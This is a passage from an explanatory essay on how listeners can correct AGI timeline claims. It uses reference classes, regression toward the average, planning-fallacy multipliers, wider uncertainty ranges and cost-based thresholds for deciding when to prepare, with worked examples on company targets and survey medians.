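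Many forecasts also depend on conditions that listeners overlook. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that an expert who predicts a firm's revenue usually assumes there will be no war or depression. Lifland and colleagues explain that the AI Futures Project's August 2026 dates show when AI would arrive if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who wants to know when AI *will* arrive has to allow for the chance that companies go more slowly.

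Deciding whether the speaker is a planner or an observer helps a listener choose a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the choice with a publisher predicting a book's sales. Books of the same general type provide plenty of data but may have little in common with this one. Books by the same author resemble it more, but there may be only three of them, and the new one could easily outsell them all. A listener can balance these problems by using one broad class, such as dates from all AI company heads, and one narrow class, such as this company's past dates. If the speaker also gains from an early date, the listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less the claim should count.

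### Moving an estimate towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky's correction deals with estimates that are too extreme. Suppose an editor likes a new novel better than 95% of the manuscripts she has seen, and therefore predicts that it will outsell 95% of them. That would make sense if she could tell exactly how well books would sell. If her impressions had nothing to do with sales, she should predict average sales for every book. Since her ability is somewhere between the two, so is the best prediction:

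corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (estimate − class average).

Here *r* is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes, from 0 for useless estimates to 1 for estimates that track outcomes perfectly.

Suppose someone says AGI is 24 months away, and that comparable goals have taken 60 months on average. The 60 is invented for illustration.

| *r* | Calculation | Corrected estimate |
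|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 + 0 × (24 − 60) | 60 months |
| 0.3 | 60 + 0.3 × (24 − 60) | 49 months |
| 0.77 | 60 + 0.77 × (24 − 60) | 32 months |
| 1 | 60 + 1 × (24 − 60) | 24 months |

The thesis students' predictions had a correlation of .77 with their finishing times, but the students had nearly finished when they made them. The right figure for AGI forecasts is probably much lower. The formula can also move a date earlier. With the same class and an *r* of 0.3, a claim of 120 months becomes 78.

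Without a record of past estimates, a listener can get a rough *r* by estimating how often the forecaster would put two outcomes in the right order. Kahneman and Tversky would ask the editor how often she could tell which of two novels will sell more. If she would be right 80% of the time, *r* is about 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. For an AI forecaster, the listener would estimate how often the milestone predicted to come first did so. An *r* of 0.3 corresponds to ordering 65% of pairs correctly, and 0.77 to about 88%. People tend to overestimate this percentage because they remember the striking cases in which a strong first impression was right.

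The formula alone does not correct for the planning fallacy. The average thesis student predicted 33.9 days, and the average thesis took 55.5. Putting those figures into the formula with an *r* of .77 gives about 39 days, which is still more than two weeks too early. The formula assumes estimates are too high about as often as too low, but these students mostly guessed too low.

A listener who knows of such a shared bias should remove it first. The thesis students took 1.64 times as long as they predicted, so a speaker with the same bias who says 24 months should have said about 39. Moving 39 towards the class average of 60 gives 54 months if *r* is 0.3 and 44 months if it is 0.77.

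A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a class average for AGI. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant data, and they suggested estimating the missing figures from present cases and known trends. If some projects in the class never finished, the listener should use the median instead of the average. Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedure as a suggestion for better practice and said nobody had systematically tested it.

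The formula will also almost never predict something unprecedented, such as AGI. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation because a forecaster who tries to spot exceptional cases will wrongly pick out many ordinary ones. This is a good reason to be cautious when yet another startup promises to change the world, but a weaker reason to dismiss a claim backed by strong evidence about the particular case, because such evidence justifies a higher *r*.

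### Six multipliers for the same claim

A simpler method is to multiply the predicted wait by how many times longer than predicted similar claims took to come true. The table applies several multipliers to the claim "AGI in two years", made at the end of 2026.

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | 24 months becomes | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students doing the computer tutorial | 1.24 | 30 months | Mid-2029 |
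| Students finishing a thesis | 1.64 | 39 months | Spring 2030 |
| Students' projects with deadlines | 1.83 | 44 months | Summer 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, at 65% to 75% of its pace | 1.33 to 1.54 | 32 to 37 months | Summer 2029 to early 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, at 70% to 90% of its pace | 1.11 to 1.43 | 27 to 34 months | Spring to autumn 2029 |
| Todd's rule for company heads | 1 to 3 | 24 to 72 months | End of 2028 to end of 2032 |

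*Guessing means*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that students expected to take 6 days on projects with deadlines and took 11. Students in all three studies underestimated how long they would need, but correcting their estimates means adding anywhere from about a quarter to over four-fifths. Todd's rule is that whatever company heads say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months.

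The two rows for *AI 2027* show how quickly a multiplier can change. Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their first estimate once by July 2026, and in August the group's range was 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

A single multiplier also averages very different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power, and averaged within categories first so that computing power wouldn't dominate the total. By mid-2025, the best score on the SWE-bench Verified programming test had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Dividing 24 months by a fifth gives ten years. Revenue, by contrast, ran ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38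 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Whether the programming score or revenue is the better guide to AGI depends on what AI still lacks.

Multipliers from short forecasts may also be wrong for long ones, because delays may not grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. The thesis students' overrun implies that a 24-month claim is more than a year too early if people run over by a fixed share of the predicted time, but only three weeks too early if they run over by a fixed amount.

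The pace of progress can also change. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 24 months, but AI progresses at 75% of the expected speed for the first year, and then at 150% because AI is helping with research. AI makes nine months' worth of the expected progress in the first year. The remaining 15 months' worth takes ten months, so AGI arrives after 22 months, two months before the claimed date. A listener who extrapolated from the first year's pace would have expected it after 32 months.

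For these reasons, it makes more sense to use the multipliers to get a range of possible answers than to look for the one right multiplier. For this claim, most of them give an estimate between 27 and 44 months.

### How wide, and what if it never comes?

Simply telling people to widen their ranges does little good, according to Kahneman and Tversky, because nobody knows how far to go. They suggest starting from the range for the whole class:

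width for this case = width for the class × √(1 − *r*²).

If the middle 90% of past cases span 100 months, an *r* of 0.3 narrows that range only to about 95 months, and an *r* of 0.77 narrows it to about 64. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students were surprised at how little a moderately good predictor narrows the range. If a speaker's range is much narrower than the calculated one, the listener can choose a width between the two.

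People are especially overconfident about things they know little about, and nobody is familiar with the arrival of AGI. Kahneman and Tversky asked people for ranges that were 98% sure to contain the distance between two cities. The true distance fell outside 15% of the ranges for London and Tel Aviv, and 28% of those for New Delhi and Beijing, which are about as far apart. People gave wider ranges for the less familiar pair, but not wide enough.

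The listener should also widen a single expert's range to account for disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for roughly half of the total variance in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. Including the disagreement therefore roughly doubles the variance. The width of a range grows with the square root of the variance, so the new range should be about √2, or 1.4, times as wide. A ten-year range would become about 14 years.

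Most of the extra width belongs on the late side of the range. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2027, a 50% chance by January 2029 and a 90% chance by January 2050. His 90% date is 21 years after his median, and his 10% date is two years before it.

Some forecasts leave out failure, as the curriculum team's did. A listener can correct for this by setting aside a share of the probability, *q*, for "much later or never". The adjusted median is then the date by which the original forecast gives a probability of 0.5 / (1 − *q*), which is 62.5% if *q* is 20%. If a forecast gives a 50% chance by spring 2030 and a 62.5% chance by the end of 2031, this adjustment moves its median from spring 2030 to the end of 2031. Halstead's forecast already gives 10% to dates after January 2050, so setting aside a full extra share would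 count some of the same doubt twice.

### Keeping score

The record should contain the test for the milestone, the probability for each date, the reasons for the correction, and the evidence that would change the listener's mind. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) handles that last item well, stating in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027, and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade.

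Without such a record, people can keep arguing about whether a vague claim came true. One of the four failed predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger is Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Someone could defend it by pointing to the programmers who used agents that year, because "join the workforce" has no agreed test.

Near-term events can test a forecast before its milestone is due. Lifland and Kokotajlo recommend writing down a detailed path, measuring how fast events follow it, and adjusting the rest of the forecast. But they expected that even by the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether AI's rapid improvement would begin in 2027.

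### A company's target for its own system

In September 2026, OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher was 18 months away. A listener could count the target as met if the system finishes most of a set of research projects chosen by outsiders, without human help.

The date is a target OpenAI set for its own work. One reference class is the recent dates from company heads, for which Todd's rule gives 18 to 54 months. His middle multiplier, 2, gives 36 months, or September 2029. A narrower class is OpenAI's own research goals. It has only one member so far, the research intern, which OpenAI says arrived on time. That suggests no correction, but the intern was an easier goal and OpenAI judged the result itself.

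Weighting the two classes equally gives 27 months, or December 2028. The listener might set aside 15% for "much later or never", in case research needs abilities that today's methods can't produce. The overall median then falls where the rest of the forecast reaches a cumulative probability of 59%, perhaps in the middle of 2029. If the rest of the forecast gives a 30% chance of meeting the target date, the same as the share of thesis students who finished by their best estimates, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.85, or about 26%.

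The correction here moves the predicted date later by a little over a year. Most of that correction is based on how other company heads have behaved, so the listener should reduce it if OpenAI meets its next few goals by tests that outsiders accept.

### An outside model's median

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their definition depends on what a company would prefer, which nobody can observe directly. The listener therefore needs an observable substitute, such as whether AI working alone produces research as good as a leading human team's.

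These forecasters are observers, though they are also campaigning for a pause. Their own record is a natural reference class, but they have moved their dates both earlier and later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues had told readers they would. The other reference class is outside forecasts of AI one year ahead, and the survey that Epoch AI scored also had errors in both directions.

Neither class gives a good reason to move the middle date, so the listener leaves it unchanged. The listener still has to account for the range and the assumptions. Suppose "probably" means a 60% chance by the end of 2027. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If the listener gives a 10% chance to a slowdown that would push the date past 2027, the figure falls to 54%. The listener might also allow a 15% chance that the approach is badly wrong and the date is much later, because the recent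 speed-up was very unlikely under the group's previous model. This second adjustment lowers the figure to about 46%.

The added assumptions move the overall median to some time in 2028, slightly later than the published forecast. It would be a mistake to multiply the date by 1.64 as well, because that ratio comes from students finishing a thesis.

### A survey median decades away

The 2023 survey's median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. The respondents build AI, but they count as observers here because they were forecasting the whole field. They also assumed that science would continue without disruption.

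One possible reference class is earlier surveys of the same field. The milestones in them that AI has reached have recently tended to come before the predicted date. Another class is forecasts of fast-improving technologies such as solar power, which were also mostly too late. Both suggest moving the date earlier. The thesis students' multiplier would instead stretch the 24 years between 2023 and 2047 to 39, moving the date to 2062.

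The evidence shows the direction of the correction more clearly than its size. On the mathematics question, an expected wait of about 30 years turned out to be 21 months. The same ratio would have put high-level machine intelligence in early 2025, but it did not arrive then. The researchers' own revisions suggest a smaller correction. Their median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another revision of that size would give 2034. They had surely already expected some of the evidence since then, so a listener might move the date by half as much, to about 2040.

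The range should be very wide. The researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and their date for full automation of labor suggests that many doubted AI would take over whole occupations this century. Leaving a 20% chance for dates after 2060 would reflect that doubt.

### Preparing too soon or too late

Adding a margin is usually the cautious choice for a railway, because running out of money halfway is worse than having some left over. The right margin depends on how bad a shortfall would be. Flyvbjerg suggests that an investor with many projects can accept a 50% risk of going over budget on each one, because savings on one project can cover losses on another. Someone with a single project and no other money should accept a much lower risk. Reducing the risk to 10% means adding 45% to a road budget and 68% to a rail budget. But if the reserve is too large, contractors may spend it simply because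 it is there.

Adding time to a predicted AI date can increase risk if AGI would be dangerous, because people who assume a later date will prepare less. A later date is the safer assumption when people would otherwise make costly, irreversible changes because they expect AGI. For example, hospitals that had stopped training radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction would have had too few of them years later.

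A listener can compare these costs directly. Let *E* be the cost of preparing too soon, and *L* the cost of being unprepared if AI does arrive in time. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is greater than

*E* / (*E* + *L*).

Suppose a government could train staff to test automated AI researchers, and being unprepared would do nine times as much damage as training staff too soon. It should train them if the chance that such systems arrive by March 2028 is above 10%. A company considering closing its graduate training program might face three times as much damage from acting too soon as from acting too late. It should wait until that chance is above 75%.

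Someone who treated OpenAI's target as an even bet would use 50%, and the adjusted figure was about 26%. At either figure, the government should train its staff and the company should keep its training program, so neither has to settle how large the discount should be. The size of the discount does matter to a university that would start redesigning its courses if the probability were at least 40%, since it should begin now if it uses 50% but wait if it uses 26%.
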